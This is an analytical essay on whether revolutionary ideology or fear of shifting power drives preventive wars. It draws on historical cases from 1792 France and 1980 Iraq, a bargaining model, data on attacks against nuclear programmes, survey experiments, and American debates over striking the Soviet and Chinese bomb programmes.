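By 1791 French revolutionaries had limited the king's powers, and many noble officers had fled abroad. Louis XVI tried to escape in June. In August Emperor Leopold II, who was Marie Antoinette's brother, and King Frederick William II of Prussia declared at Pillnitz that they would act to restore Louis's authority if the other powers joined them. Leopold knew that Britain would not, so he was promising very little. When Louis accepted a new constitution in September, Austrian ministers concluded that the threat had strengthened the moderates in Paris and made more threats that winter.

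The new threats helped the war party instead. Its leader, Jacques-Pierre Brissot, told the Jacobin Club in December 1791 that a people that had just won its liberty needed a war to consolidate it. France declared war on Austria on 20 April 1792, and Prussia joined Austria's side.

The revolutionary government thus declared the war itself, which makes 1792 a poor example of a preventive attack on a new regime and a much better example of misjudgement. In Nouri's summary of Walt's account, the war came from Prussia's wish to exploit French weakness, the struggle for power inside France, and misperceptions that strengthened the war parties on both sides. Brissot's supporters expected foreign peoples to welcome French troops, while Austria and Prussia expected a disorganised French army to collapse and fought a half-hearted campaign. The French turned back the Prussians at Valmy in September,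 and about twenty years of almost continuous war followed.

Fear that the French Revolution would spread explains less of the outbreak of war. Europe's monarchies had tolerated the revolution for almost three years, even though Austria had recently put down a revolt in its Belgian provinces. In February 1792 the British prime minister, William Pitt, told Parliament that it could reasonably expect fifteen years of peace. Britain and France went to war a year later. By then French armies had conquered Belgium, adding a strategic threat close to Britain to the ideological one, and the revolutionary assembly had offered help to all peoples seeking liberty.

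Ideology had a clearer effect on what Britain fought for. Haas quotes Pitt as saying he had "no idea of any peace being secure, unless France returned to the monarchical system", and Britain kept regime change as a high priority throughout the 1790s. A government that cared only about French power could have settled for a French withdrawal from Belgium. But Pitt negotiated with the republic later in the decade, so he was prepared to compromise on regime change when the war went badly.

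### Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980

The Iranian revolution of 1979 replaced the Shah with an Islamic Republic under Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who called on Iraqis to overthrow their government. Saddam Hussein's secular Ba'ath Party, in which Sunni Arabs held most of the power, governed a Shia-majority country. Saddam already faced an Islamist opposition among the Shia, the condition under which Nelson expects rulers to fear contagion. In April 1980 militants tried to kill Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's closest associates, and Saddam had the leading Shia cleric Muhammad Baqir al-Sadr executed.

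The revolution had also weakened Iran's army. Thaler (2023) argues that new revolutionary governments neglect foreign threats when much of the old regime's army survives, because they worry more about a coup. Iran's old army remained largely intact, so the government concentrated on protecting itself from its own officers, which made the army less effective.

Iraq also had a territorial grievance. Under the Algiers Agreement of 1975, it had accepted a border along the deepest channel of the Shatt al-Arab, the river at the head of the Persian Gulf. In return, Iran had agreed to stop supporting Kurdish rebels in Iraq and to hand back some disputed land. Saddam said Iran had broken both promises.

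*Saddam Hussein and His Advisers Discussing Iraq's Decision to Go to War* (1980), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, is a translated recording of Saddam's meeting with senior party leaders on 16 September 1980, six days before the invasion. Saddam told them that Iraq had signed the 1975 agreement because it was nearly out of ammunition and its air force had only three heavy bombs left. Now his troops had retaken about 250 square kilometres along the border, and Iranian soldiers had abandoned working tanks and boxes of supplies. His deputy, Izzat al-Duri, called the situation "a historical chance" and warned that the river would be harder to retake at any other time, even if Iraq were stronger.

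This is good evidence for the window of opportunity that Walt describes, but rather weak evidence that ideology was the main motive. Saddam said he would take the land back from either the Shah or Khomeini. He added that he would do so even if the new regime had not provoked him, provided Iraq had the strength. He also did not describe Khomeini as a growing danger. He thought Iranians had stopped obeying Khomeini's orders and that Iraqi troops could reach the heartland of Iran, though he said he did not want a full-scale war.

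But others at the meeting did mention the revolution. Ali Abu Hassan recalled that Khomeini had claimed he was coming to liberate Iraq, and complained of efforts since the revolution to destabilise the country. In *Revolution and War*, Nelson (2018) weighs geopolitical gain against fear of revolution and concludes that Saddam invaded primarily because he feared that the revolution would spread to Iraq. Saddam also had a reason to stress territory in front of his colleagues, since recovering lost land was a prouder motive than fear of his own Shia subjects. The recording therefore doesn't refute Nelson, but it makes it hard to be confident that fear of the revolution spreading was Saddam's main motive. That fear would probably not have led him to invade if Iran had not been militarily weak.

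Walt describes Iraq's invasion as "a preemptive military response" to feared subversion. Since Iraq did not expect an imminent Iranian invasion, "preventive" describes this motive more accurately. It also fits Walt's explanation better, because Iraq was using a temporary advantage. That advantage was smaller than Saddam thought, and the war lasted eight years and caused about a million casualties. Thaler concludes that only the Iraqi forces' hesitancy saved the Iranian regime.

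### How often revolutions lead to war

France and Iran are famous because large wars followed their revolutions. Testing whether revolutions make war more likely requires comparing them with other political changes, which the political scientist Zeev Maoz did for 1816 to 1976. According to Nouri, Maoz found that states that went through revolutionary change were about twice as likely to enter an interstate war as states that changed gradually. In the 1992 article, Walt praises Maoz's care but notes that he does not explain the association. Part of the explanation may be that defeat or exhaustion in war can cause a revolution, as it did in Russia in 1917. Unstable regions may also have more revolutions and more wars.

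Nouri examined sixty revolutions from 1789 onwards to find out which kinds produce the most conflict. He rated the resulting international tension on a seven-step scale. The lowest step includes embargoes, economic support and hostile propaganda, and the highest is intervention by more than 15,000 troops. He then used a regression to relate tension to whether a revolution lasted more than three months, whether it transformed the class structure, and whether it threatened other states. These three yes-or-no variables together accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation in tension.

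How long a revolution lasted mattered far more than whether it threatened other states. By Nouri's figures, a revolution that lasted more than three months but neither threatened other states nor transformed society would score about 4.5 on the scale, while a short one that did threaten other states would score about 0.4. Nouri uses duration as a measure of misery because longer revolutions killed more people. He suggests that longer revolutions disrupt neighbouring countries and give foreign governments time to respond.

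These results are less impressive than the 87 per cent figure suggests. All sixty cases are revolutions, so the study cannot show whether revolutions make war more likely. Foreign intervention can itself prolong a civil war, so some of the apparent effect of duration on intervention may really be the effect of intervention on duration. Hostile propaganda also counts towards both the threat score and the lowest step of the tension scale, so the two measures overlap. The study gives useful evidence that long and bloody revolutions attract foreign involvement, but it cannot show how much of that involvement came from fear of the revolutionaries' principles.

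Nouri's second test, on 77 revolutions, found almost no relationship between changes in a country's measured capabilities and international tension. He takes this as evidence against Walt's claim that revolutions weaken states and so make them more likely to be attacked. But his index combines population, industry and military strength, and would probably not reflect a sudden loss of experienced officers. Walt's argument also depends on how weak the state looks to its neighbours, which no such index measures.

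### Revolutions that alarmed few

Many revolutions lead to no major war. Walt distinguishes mass revolutions, in which society overthrows the state, from elite revolutions, in which people inside the old establishment take over. Elite revolutions usually alarm other governments less. Mustafa Kemal (later Atatürk), for example, was an army officer who abolished the sultanate in Turkey and remade much of the country's law and society, but he did not try to export his principles. Foreign governments probably also know more about what a new elite wants when it keeps many of the old officers and diplomats.

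Mexico and Cuba are harder to classify. Walt calls their revolutions near misses because the United States twice sent small forces into Mexico and considered a full invasion in 1916, and later sponsored attempts to overthrow or assassinate Fidel Castro. Nouri adds cases he thinks Walt neglects, including the French revolution of 1848. The conservative powers had fought revolutionary France in the 1790s but did not attack it in 1848, when many of them were busy with uprisings of their own. Fear of contagion was probably at its height that year, but the uprisings left these powers less able to attack.

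Ideological enemies can also cooperate. Britain allied with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it in June 1941, though Winston Churchill had fiercely opposed communism since 1917. Haas accepts such cases but argues that ideological distance makes states need a stronger incentive to ally, delays the alliance or causes it to break up early. This argument is hard to test as it stands, because one can always say that the incentive for an alliance was strong enough.

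Haas (2021) refines the theory in *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, arguing that whether ideological enemies ally against a shared military threat depends on how vulnerable their regimes are to ideological change at home and on how their ideologies differ. A government that feels secure at home can more safely cooperate with a revolutionary one, which is consistent with Nelson's argument about domestic opposition. Shared ideology does not guarantee friendship, as the split between the Soviet Union and China showed.

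### Is ideology only a pretext?

A realist can object that leaders want territory or military advantage and talk about principles because it sounds better. Leaders do look for respectable reasons. At a meeting in September 1980, Saddam said he was "not looking for a legal reason" to retake the Shatt al-Arab, but that a legal case would be useful in swaying international opinion.

Haas replies with private correspondence, in which leaders had little reason to invent an ideological motive. The socialist prime minister Léon Blum complained in a letter to the French ambassador in Moscow that fear of communism was neutralising the fear of Germany and paralysing cooperation with the Soviet Union. Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister in March 1939 of his "most profound distrust of Russia" and said that its motives had little to do with liberty.

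Private letters can show that a belief was sincere, but not that it decided policy. In the same letter, Chamberlain wrote that he did not believe the Soviet Union could sustain an effective offensive, which was a judgement about power. An ally he thought both untrustworthy and weak had little to offer, and the letter does not show which concern mattered more to him.

Haas has a stronger answer: political groups within the same country often disagree about which foreign states are dangerous. In the 1930s French conservatives and Blum's supporters faced the same German and Soviet armies, but conservatives were much more afraid that an alliance with Moscow would encourage communism in France. Differences in military power between states cannot explain this kind of domestic disagreement. But this evidence, like Blum's and Chamberlain's letters, concerns the choice of allies. Neither French conservatives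 nor Chamberlain proposed attacking the Soviet Union out of distrust.

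## How to tell the two explanations apart, and what the data show

A government may distrust an ideological enemy too much to ally with it but still see no reason to attack it. Testing whether ideology helps cause preventive attacks requires working out how an attacker moved by ideology would behave differently from one that feared only a rival's growing strength. Extending the earlier bargaining example can separate two ways ideology could lead to an attack.

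### Hostility and contagion in the bargaining example

In that example, B was certain to use its new strength to cut A's share of the disputed good. Suppose now that A receives 0.7 of the good each year, in line with its chance of winning a war, and that B might leave this share alone even once it is stronger. Let h be A's hostility estimate, here the probability that B is hostile and will take whatever its strength allows.

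If B is not hostile, A keeps 0.7 a year forever by waiting, which is worth 7. If B is hostile and A's chance of winning is about to fall to 0.4, A can get at most 2.8 by waiting, as before. On average, waiting is therefore worth

7(1 − h) + 2.8h = 7 − 4.2h.

An attack is still worth 5, so A does better by attacking only if h exceeds about 0.48. The smaller the shift in power, the surer A must be that B is hostile before attacking makes sense.

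| A's chance of winning from next year (p2) | Value to A of waiting if B is hostile | Attack pays if h exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (no shift) | 5.5 | never pays |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0.33 |

The last row also covers a nuclear weapon that makes A's threat to fight worthless. Even then, A would leave B alone if it thought the chance that B was hostile was below one in three. If power is stable, A has no reason to attack even a rival it knows is hostile, because it can still get acceptable terms by threatening war.

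The strongest version of the power-shift explanation in effect sets h at 1 for every rival. A milder version lets h vary with things such as old wars and border disputes, but not with the rival's principles.

Fear of contagion can give A a reason to attack even when power is not shifting. Let k be the loss that A suffers if it waits and B's regime survives, for instance from unrest among B's sympathisers in A. With no power shift and a hostile B, waiting is worth 5.5 − k, so A does better to attack once k exceeds 0.5, or half of what the whole good yields in a year. If k exceeds 2, A does better to attack even if it knows B is harmless. These figures assume that a war would end the contagion whoever won. If only a victory by A would end it, k would have to exceed about 0.71 for a hostile B.

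Ideology can therefore raise h, which leads to an attack only if power is also shifting, or it can lead to an attack through k even if power is stable. The two effects can also combine. If p2 is 0.4 and h is 0.25, waiting is worth 5.95, and A does not attack. Adding a contagion loss of 1 lowers the value of waiting to 4.95, so A attacks. The same loss would not have led A to attack if power had been stable.

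### What each explanation predicts

| | Fear of strength alone | Ideology raises h | Fear of contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which states are attacked | Those whose programmes promise the largest power shift, whoever governs | Among equally promising programmes, those of ideologically distant governments | Those whose regimes have sympathisers in the attacker's country, with or without a programme |
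| When | Shortly before the new weapon works | Also before the weapon works, but sooner if a revolution makes the rival look more hostile | When unrest at home is serious |
| Aim | The facilities | The facilities, or the regime if the attacker expects it to rebuild | The regime |
| After a change of government in the rival state | No change in the danger while the programme continues | Less danger if the new government's principles are closer to the attacker's | No more danger if the new government abandons the revolution |

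The evidence on timing counts against contagion as a common motive for attacking nuclear programmes. Bas and Coe found that states considered attack far more often when a programme seemed close to success, but a state that feared contagion would have no reason to wait until then. Timing does little to separate the other two explanations, because a programme's closeness to success should matter whether a state fears only its rival's strength or also its principles.

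The aim of an attack is weaker evidence for either explanation than it seems. An attacker worried only about the technology may still overthrow the regime, since that would end the programme too, and an attacker that hates the regime may settle for a raid because an invasion would take too many lives and resources.

A change of government offers a better test, because it can change a regime's principles without changing its facilities or neighbours. In 1977, Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Israel approached Iran about a joint attack on Iraq's nuclear facilities. Iran, then still ruled by the Shah, had a nuclear programme of its own, and West German engineers were helping it build a nuclear power plant at Bushehr. After the revolution, Israeli leaders came to regard Iran's programme as a grave threat. The comparison favours ideology as the explanation,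 but it isn't clean, because the programme itself later changed and the new government supported armed groups that fought Israel.

### What leaders say in public

Leaders' speeches are poor evidence of which fear moved them. A government that attacks has to persuade voters, allies and lawyers. It will struggle to justify a war by saying that a neighbour will be stronger in ten years, and admitting that its own people might copy a foreign revolution would make it look weak. It can make a much more persuasive case by claiming that a reckless tyrant is about to get a terrible weapon. Leaders are therefore likely to stress the rival's hostility whatever their real motive.

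Stated aims and actual targets can also differ. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in Operation Desert Fox, which they said would degrade Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. According to Fuhrmann, the campaign seems to have hit only one site relevant to the nuclear programme, a plant that held machine tools for making centrifuges. The stated aim may still have been true, since Iraq was also suspected of having chemical and biological weapons. But someone who relied on the announcement would probably overestimate how much of the campaign was meant to prevent an Iraqi nuclear weapon.

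Even sincere statements about a regime may have little to do with its ideology. Brent Scowcroft, US national security adviser during the 1991 Gulf War, thought Saddam Hussein's "notoriously mercurial" behaviour made an Iraqi bomb more dangerous. George W. Bush objected to an Iranian bomb partly because Iran's government was "non-transparent". Either worry, about one man's temperament or about secrecy, could apply to a ruler with no revolutionary principles.

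### Which nuclear programmes states have attacked

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another state's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. In their statistical analysis, three conditions made this more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state with the programme, and divergent foreign policy interests.

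The coefficient on violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If past conflict made no difference, an estimate that far from zero would occur in only about one in 200 samples. The plausible range is wide, from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the study is better evidence that past conflict matters than of how much. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figures. This makes a computing error unlikely, but it does not test whether the list of cases is complete.

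In terms of the bargaining example, all three conditions are reasons for a higher h. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that a large power shift is enough to provoke an attack whoever governs the rising state. But the study compares only states with nuclear programmes, and any of those programmes could bring a large power shift, so we can't tell from it whether hostility would lead to attack without such a shift.

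Of the three conditions, only autocracy resembles ideology, and Fuhrmann explains its role in terms of institutions. He argues that legislatures and courts restrain democratic leaders, whereas an autocrat can more easily threaten others with a bomb or use it first in a crisis. This argument would apply to a conservative king as much as to a revolutionary.

Fuhrmann also observes that every non-nuclear state whose facilities were attacked was a non-democracy, although Australia, Britain, France and India, all democracies, built or considered building the bomb. Some attacks that governments considered but did not carry out were aimed at democracies. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear facility at Dimona during the 1967 crisis, and Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in 1984. Israel and India had each already fought the state that was considering the attack.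 Each was also militarily stronger than that state, which may explain why neither attack took place. Democracies may have escaped attack partly because they could defend themselves and retaliate.

Algeria's case suggests that a hostile ideology is not enough to provoke an attack. It had a one-party government that came out of a revolutionary war, it was slow even to consider normal relations with Israel, and it may have wanted nuclear weapons. Israel did not bomb Algeria's reactors, and Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the absence of a major war between the two countries. Algeria was also much further from Israel than Iraq was, so Israel could have had military reasons for not attacking.

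The South African case, by contrast, fits the ideological explanation better. In the 1970s the Soviet Union detected what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test and asked the United States to help attack an important nuclear plant there, but the United States did not agree. The Soviet Union and South Africa had never fought a war and were thousands of miles apart, but the communist Soviet government had obvious ideological reasons to fear an anti-communist, white-minority government with a nuclear bomb. However, the two countries were also strategic rivals, since South African troops had recently fought Soviet-backed forces in Angola.

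Many of the attacks are weak evidence about preventive motives because they took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Allied commandos and bombers attacked the heavy-water plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's atomic programme. Iraq repeatedly bombed Bushehr in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry. Attacking a reactor adds much less risk for a state already at war than for a state at peace.

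Only four attacks on Fuhrmann's list took place outside a continuing war between states. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States attacked Iraqi facilities in 1993 and, with Britain, in 1998. All four targets belonged to governments of the Ba'ath Party, an Arab nationalist movement with rival branches in Iraq and Syria. Both governments were autocratic, had fought their attackers, and had weaker air forces. Any of these facts could explain all four attacks. The 1993 attack was also not purely preventive, since its purpose was to punish Iraq for obstructing weapons inspectors.

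Researchers disagree about which attacks to count. Bélanger (2018), in *The Reputation for Restraint*, finds only two peacetime attacks by the United States on nuclear programmes, the bombing of 1998 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. This count leaves out the 1993 attack and includes a full-scale war. With so few cases, a single decision about what to include can change a statistical result.

Bélanger also offers a different account of what lowers h. He argues that the United States reserves preventive attacks for adversaries, and that American officials who oppose an attack will cite the rival's past restraint as evidence that it can be deterred. An attack becomes much less likely if they can show such restraint. If he is right, a revolutionary government could protect itself by behaving cautiously without moderating its principles. Haas's theory implies that this would be difficult, because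 leaders who expect the worst of an ideological enemy tend to discount its good behaviour.

### Retaliation and unequal power

In an earlier version of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred states from attacking nuclear programmes. This agrees with the bargaining example, in which higher costs of war often fail to prevent an attack.

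Individual decisions suggest that the expected harm to the attacker matters more. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved plans to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, then called off the raid at the last minute. According to Fuhrmann, Indian officials held back partly because they feared condemnation abroad. Expected military losses helped dissuade the United States from bombing North Korea in 1994. One reason for the disagreement may be that the dataset includes attacks that governments seriously considered, even if they then abandoned them because of the likely retaliation. The prospect of harm could have little effect on whether leaders ask for a plan but a large effect on whether they carry it out.

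Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, argues that preventive conflict is more likely between states that are very unequal to begin with, because a smaller power shift is then enough to make bargaining fail. The stronger state expects to suffer less in a war, and it may give extra weight to a victory that is almost certain.

In the basic bargaining example, with B sure to exploit its strength, A had a 70 per cent chance of winning and expected losses of 2, and a fall of about 5.6 percentage points in that chance was enough to make attacking worthwhile. If A has an even chance and expects losses of 3, the fall has to be about 9 points. If it has a 90 per cent chance and expects losses of 1, a fall of little more than 2 points is enough.

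Schub reports that his statistical tests support the prediction. He also finds that power transitions in which the rising state catches up with or overtakes its rival are not particularly likely to produce preventive conflict, though scholars have long considered them especially dangerous. This finding supports Levy's view that preventive attackers tend to be the stronger side, contrary to Lindley's figures. It also fits the four peacetime attacks on nuclear facilities, in which the attacker was always much stronger than the target.

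Unequal power makes the ideological explanation harder to test. The United States and Israel are strong democracies, and the states they attacked were weak autocracies. Someone who compared only the regimes might conclude that ideology mattered, even if the attackers chose these targets just because they could not hit back very hard.

### Keeping the weapon the same in survey experiments

Researchers can't randomly assign governments to real countries, but they can do it in a survey. Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, asked people in the United States and Britain whether they would support military strikes against a hypothetical country close to developing nuclear weapons. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that the country was a democracy, and the rest read that it was not.

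Support for an attack was substantially lower when the country was a democracy. Respondents found a democracy's bomb less threatening and thought attacking a democracy was more immoral. The difference did not arise mainly because they expected an attack on a democracy to do more harm to their own country or to be more likely to fail.

This is the best available evidence that the type of regime can change h while the weapon stays the same. The moral objection is a separate effect that the bargaining example leaves out. It acts as another reason not to attack, and could protect a democracy even from a country whose citizens feared it.

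It is less clear what respondents take the word "democracy" to mean. Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey repeated the experiment in a 2018 study and asked respondents to guess details about the country that the scenario had left out. Those who read about a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, Christian, mostly white, a trading partner of the United States and an American ally. The assumption about alliance matters most here, because people have strategic reasons not to fear an ally's weapons. Tomz and Weeks had fixed or varied some strategic details in their scenario, which should reduce the problem.

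Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024), in *Separate but Unequal*, argue that race explains much of the effect. They told all their American respondents whether the country was a democracy, and told two-thirds of them whether its population was mostly white or non-white. In their analysis, the preference for sparing democracies came entirely from respondents who scored higher on a measure of ethnocentrism, the belief that one's own group is culturally superior. Among the most ethnocentric, that preference disappeared when the country was non-white. In a second, larger survey, describing the country as non-white reduced the effect of democracy by 45 per cent.

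Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed. In the first survey, describing the country as a democracy lowered the average support score for strikes by 0.31 when the scenario left out race and by 0.25 when it specified it. The difference between these two effects could easily be due to chance. Race by itself had no statistically significant effect on support. They also found that only about 16 per cent of respondents in the 2018 experiment thought the democracy was likely to be mostly white, compared with 6 per cent for the non-democracy.

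Tomz and Weeks make the stronger case for the population as a whole, since democracy still has a clear effect when respondents know the country's race. The second survey is less conclusive. By their calculation, the smaller effect it found for non-white countries just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Race may therefore explain part of the effect, perhaps more of it among ethnocentric respondents.

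An experiment in China raises a problem for explanations based on ideological distance. *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* reports that Chinese respondents were as reluctant to use force against democracies as people in liberal democracies are. If people feared regimes unlike their own, citizens of an authoritarian state should be more willing to attack a democracy than to attack another authoritarian state. But China's government describes its own system as a kind of democracy, so some respondents may have thought the democratic country resembled theirs.

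All these experiments measure what the public would support. Leaders have intelligence reports and military advisers, and they are responsible if an attack goes wrong. They may care less than voters about a single word describing the regime, or they may use that word because they know how voters will react to it.

### When ideology changes estimates of power

In the argument so far, ideology affects A's estimate of B's intentions but not its estimate of B's strength. The two estimates may be harder to separate in practice. *Beyond Power Politics* proposes that people's ideologies affect how threatening another country seems to them, that this affects how powerful they think it is, and that both perceptions influence the policies they prefer. The article opens with Henry Kissinger's refusal in 1969 to believe that "a little fourth-rate power like North Vietnam" had no breaking point.

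The article draws on surveys and voting records that show political differences within countries. American Republicans usually take a harder line in foreign policy than Democrats, and right-wing legislators in Europe vote more often for military deployments. Foreign military power cannot explain these disagreements, just as it cannot explain those among the French parties of the 1930s. But a general preference for tougher policies is different from fear of a particular regime. The article's three case studies are meant only to show that its own proposal is plausible, and it leaves causal tests to later research.

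If the proposal is right, even a private memo about the balance of power may reflect ideology, so finding that leaders talked mostly about power would not rule ideology out. An official who despises a regime might underestimate its army and think an attack would be easy, while another who fears its principles might exaggerate how quickly it could build a weapon. A historian would have to compare these estimates with what was known at the time.

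### Whether democracies attack preventively

The attacker's own regime may matter too. The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in 1992 that democracies do not fight preventive wars. In his account, a declining democracy accommodates a rising democracy and seeks allies against a rising autocracy, partly because voters are reluctant to fight a war now to avert a danger that may never arrive.

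Levy disputes the claim, and Israel is an obvious difficulty for it. Israel was a democracy when it attacked Egypt in 1956, partly in response to the Czech arms purchase, and when it bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. The United States came close to attacking North Korea in 1994. William Perry, then defence secretary, later said that American officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop" North Korea's nuclear programme. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is another counterexample if its motive was preventive.

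A defender of Schweller could limit the claim to full-scale wars between great powers. That would exclude these cases, but the claim would then barely apply to limited strikes on nuclear facilities. Democracies carried out all four peacetime attacks on Fuhrmann's list. Strikes burden the attacker far less than a war does, and if the survey experiments are a guide, voters object less when the target is an autocracy. Democratic institutions may therefore affect which states a democracy attacks more than whether it attacks preventively.

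### Regime type and revolutionary ideology

Most of this research classifies governments by how democratic they are, which is a poor measure of how revolutionary they are. The Shah's Iran was undemocratic, and so is the Islamic Republic. But the Islamic Republic holds elections, though it restricts who may stand, whereas the Shah allowed only one legal party in his last years. A researcher who measured the threat by how autocratic Iran was could miss the revolution, or even conclude that Iran had become less threatening.

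The same measure also groups conservative dictatorships with revolutionary ones. South Korea and Taiwan both pursued nuclear weapons under authoritarian governments in the 1970s. The United States pressed them to stop but did not bomb them. Both governments were anti-communist, and both depended on American protection, so the United States could threaten to withdraw its support instead of using force. These cases suggest that autocracy alone does not provoke an attack, but they cannot show whether anti-communism or dependence on the United States mattered more.

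Revolutions also tend to create other causes of attack. A new revolutionary regime may fight its neighbours, lose its allies and seek a nuclear weapon because it feels threatened. By the time another state considers bombing its programme, the two may already have fought a war. A statistical model that controls for that war could underestimate the effect of ideology, because the war was partly a result of ideology. If the model leaves the war out, its estimate for ideology could be too high because it includes the effects of an ordinary rivalry.

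The list of cases may also be distorted. It omits governments that never started a programme because they feared attack. Attacks that governments considered and rejected are easier to find where archives are open and former officials write memoirs, so researchers probably know more about American plans than about Soviet or Iraqi ones. This makes it hard to judge how often dictatorships considered attacking a programme and decided against it.

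## The Soviet and Chinese bombs: attacks considered and rejected

American officials discussed attacking the Soviet nuclear programme after 1945 and the Chinese one in the early 1960s, and decided against it both times. Each programme was about to give the world's most powerful weapon to a communist government with ambitions beyond its borders, so the United States had reason to fear both the rival's strength and its ideology. American archives have especially full records on both programmes.

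### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From August 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project to build them, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would let only firm and fully trusted allies have such weapons, and would destroy the capacity of any other country that started to make them. His criterion was the country's relationship with the United States, not its strength or whether it was communist.

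The Office of Net Assessment report names Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among those whose reasoning pointed towards preventive war against Stalin. Churchill, then leader of the opposition, said in 1948 that the West was more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if it made its demands before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

Russell went further, though writers often misstate his proposal. He wanted a world authority with a monopoly of atomic weapons, and between 1945 and 1948 he argued that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept such an authority. He never called for an attack without warning. He expected Soviet leaders to give way, but he was prepared for war if they refused. In a private letter of May 1948 he accepted that the Soviet army might overrun western Europe, and still thought a war worthwhile because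 it would wipe out communism and establish world government. He gave up the idea once the Soviet Union had the bomb, later denied having held it, and admitted in a BBC interview in 1959 that he had.

American planners doubted they could win such a war without unacceptable losses. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million within two years of victory. It had roughly a dozen atomic bombs in mid-1947 and fifty a year later. Western governments believed the Soviet army could reach the English Channel, although many of its divisions were well under strength.

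In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan for an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. They estimated the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They did not expect it to make the Soviet government surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The plan was for a war that the Soviet Union had started, but a preventive war would have faced the same problem.

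Another reason preventive war never got a serious hearing, according to the Office of Net Assessment report, was the influence of the diplomat George Kennan, who thought Stalin much less adventurous than Hitler. In a 1947 article, Kennan argued that Soviet ideology encouraged patience, because leaders who believed capitalism was doomed had no need to hurry. If he was right, a revolutionary ideology can make a regime permanently hostile but less likely to start a war, whereas the ideological explanation usually assumes that a hostile regime is more likely to start one.

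### Truman and Eisenhower

The Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 led some American officials to talk openly about preventive war. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the remark. A few days later Major General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered, and the Air Force suspended him. Truman told the country in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, and Bélanger quotes a similar line ("You don't 'prevent' anything but peace") from Truman's memoirs.

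NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950, also rejected preventive war. In it, officials led by Paul Nitze described the Soviet Union as driven by a fanatical faith and forecast that by 1954 the Soviets would have enough bombs for a devastating surprise attack. The officials therefore feared both Soviet ideology and a large, rapid shift in power. But they doubted that atomic bombing would force the Soviet government to give in, expected the Soviet army to dominate most of Europe and Asia in the meantime, and thought that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

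President Dwight Eisenhower faced the question again after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. The next month he wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might become so expensive that the United States would have to consider whether its duty to future generations was to start a war at the most favourable moment. Powell makes the same argument from the cost of deterrence. In 1954 a study group advising the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. The Army's chief of staff, General Matthew Ridgway, condemned the idea as contrary to the principles on which the country was founded.

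At the end of that year, Eisenhower approved a policy that rejected both preventive war and acts intended to provoke one. He had come to think that even a victory would be useless. He asked a group of officers what the civilised world would do with an area from the Elbe to Vladivostok left starving and without a government.

Historians disagree about which reason for American restraint mattered most. The Office of Net Assessment report gives most weight to a strong American moral aversion to starting wars. In a book reviewed in Christianity Today's *Radical Asymmetry*, Lyle Goldstein of the US Naval War College attributes the restraint to fear of Soviet conventional forces and reluctance to violate international norms, rather than to fear of Soviet nuclear weapons.

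The record doesn't clearly show which of these reasons prevented an attack. In the late 1940s the United States had too few bombs to be sure of winning. By 1953 it had more than a thousand, but by then the Soviet Union could have used its own against American allies and perhaps American cities. An attack never looked both decisive and possible without heavy losses, so nobody can know whether the moral objection alone would have prevented one. Eisenhower's 1953 letter suggests that he, at least, did not consider that objection absolute.

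### Kennedy and the Chinese programme

China was a much weaker opponent than the Soviet Union. Mao Zedong authorised a nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait, and the Soviet Union helped him until 1959. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace what American leaders considered doing about the programme.

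President John F. Kennedy intensely feared China's nuclear programme. One of his advisers recalled that he thought a Chinese test was likely to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main reason to negotiate a nuclear test ban with the Soviet Union was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. He expected China to be the United States' main antagonist from the late 1960s on.

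Kennedy, like his government's experts, also thought Soviet leaders were more responsible than Chinese leaders about the dangers of nuclear war, so he hoped to enlist the Soviet government against China's. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) includes a diary entry about a White House meeting in June 1963. William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, said there that if the United States and the Soviet Union could get together, they could handle China "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities".

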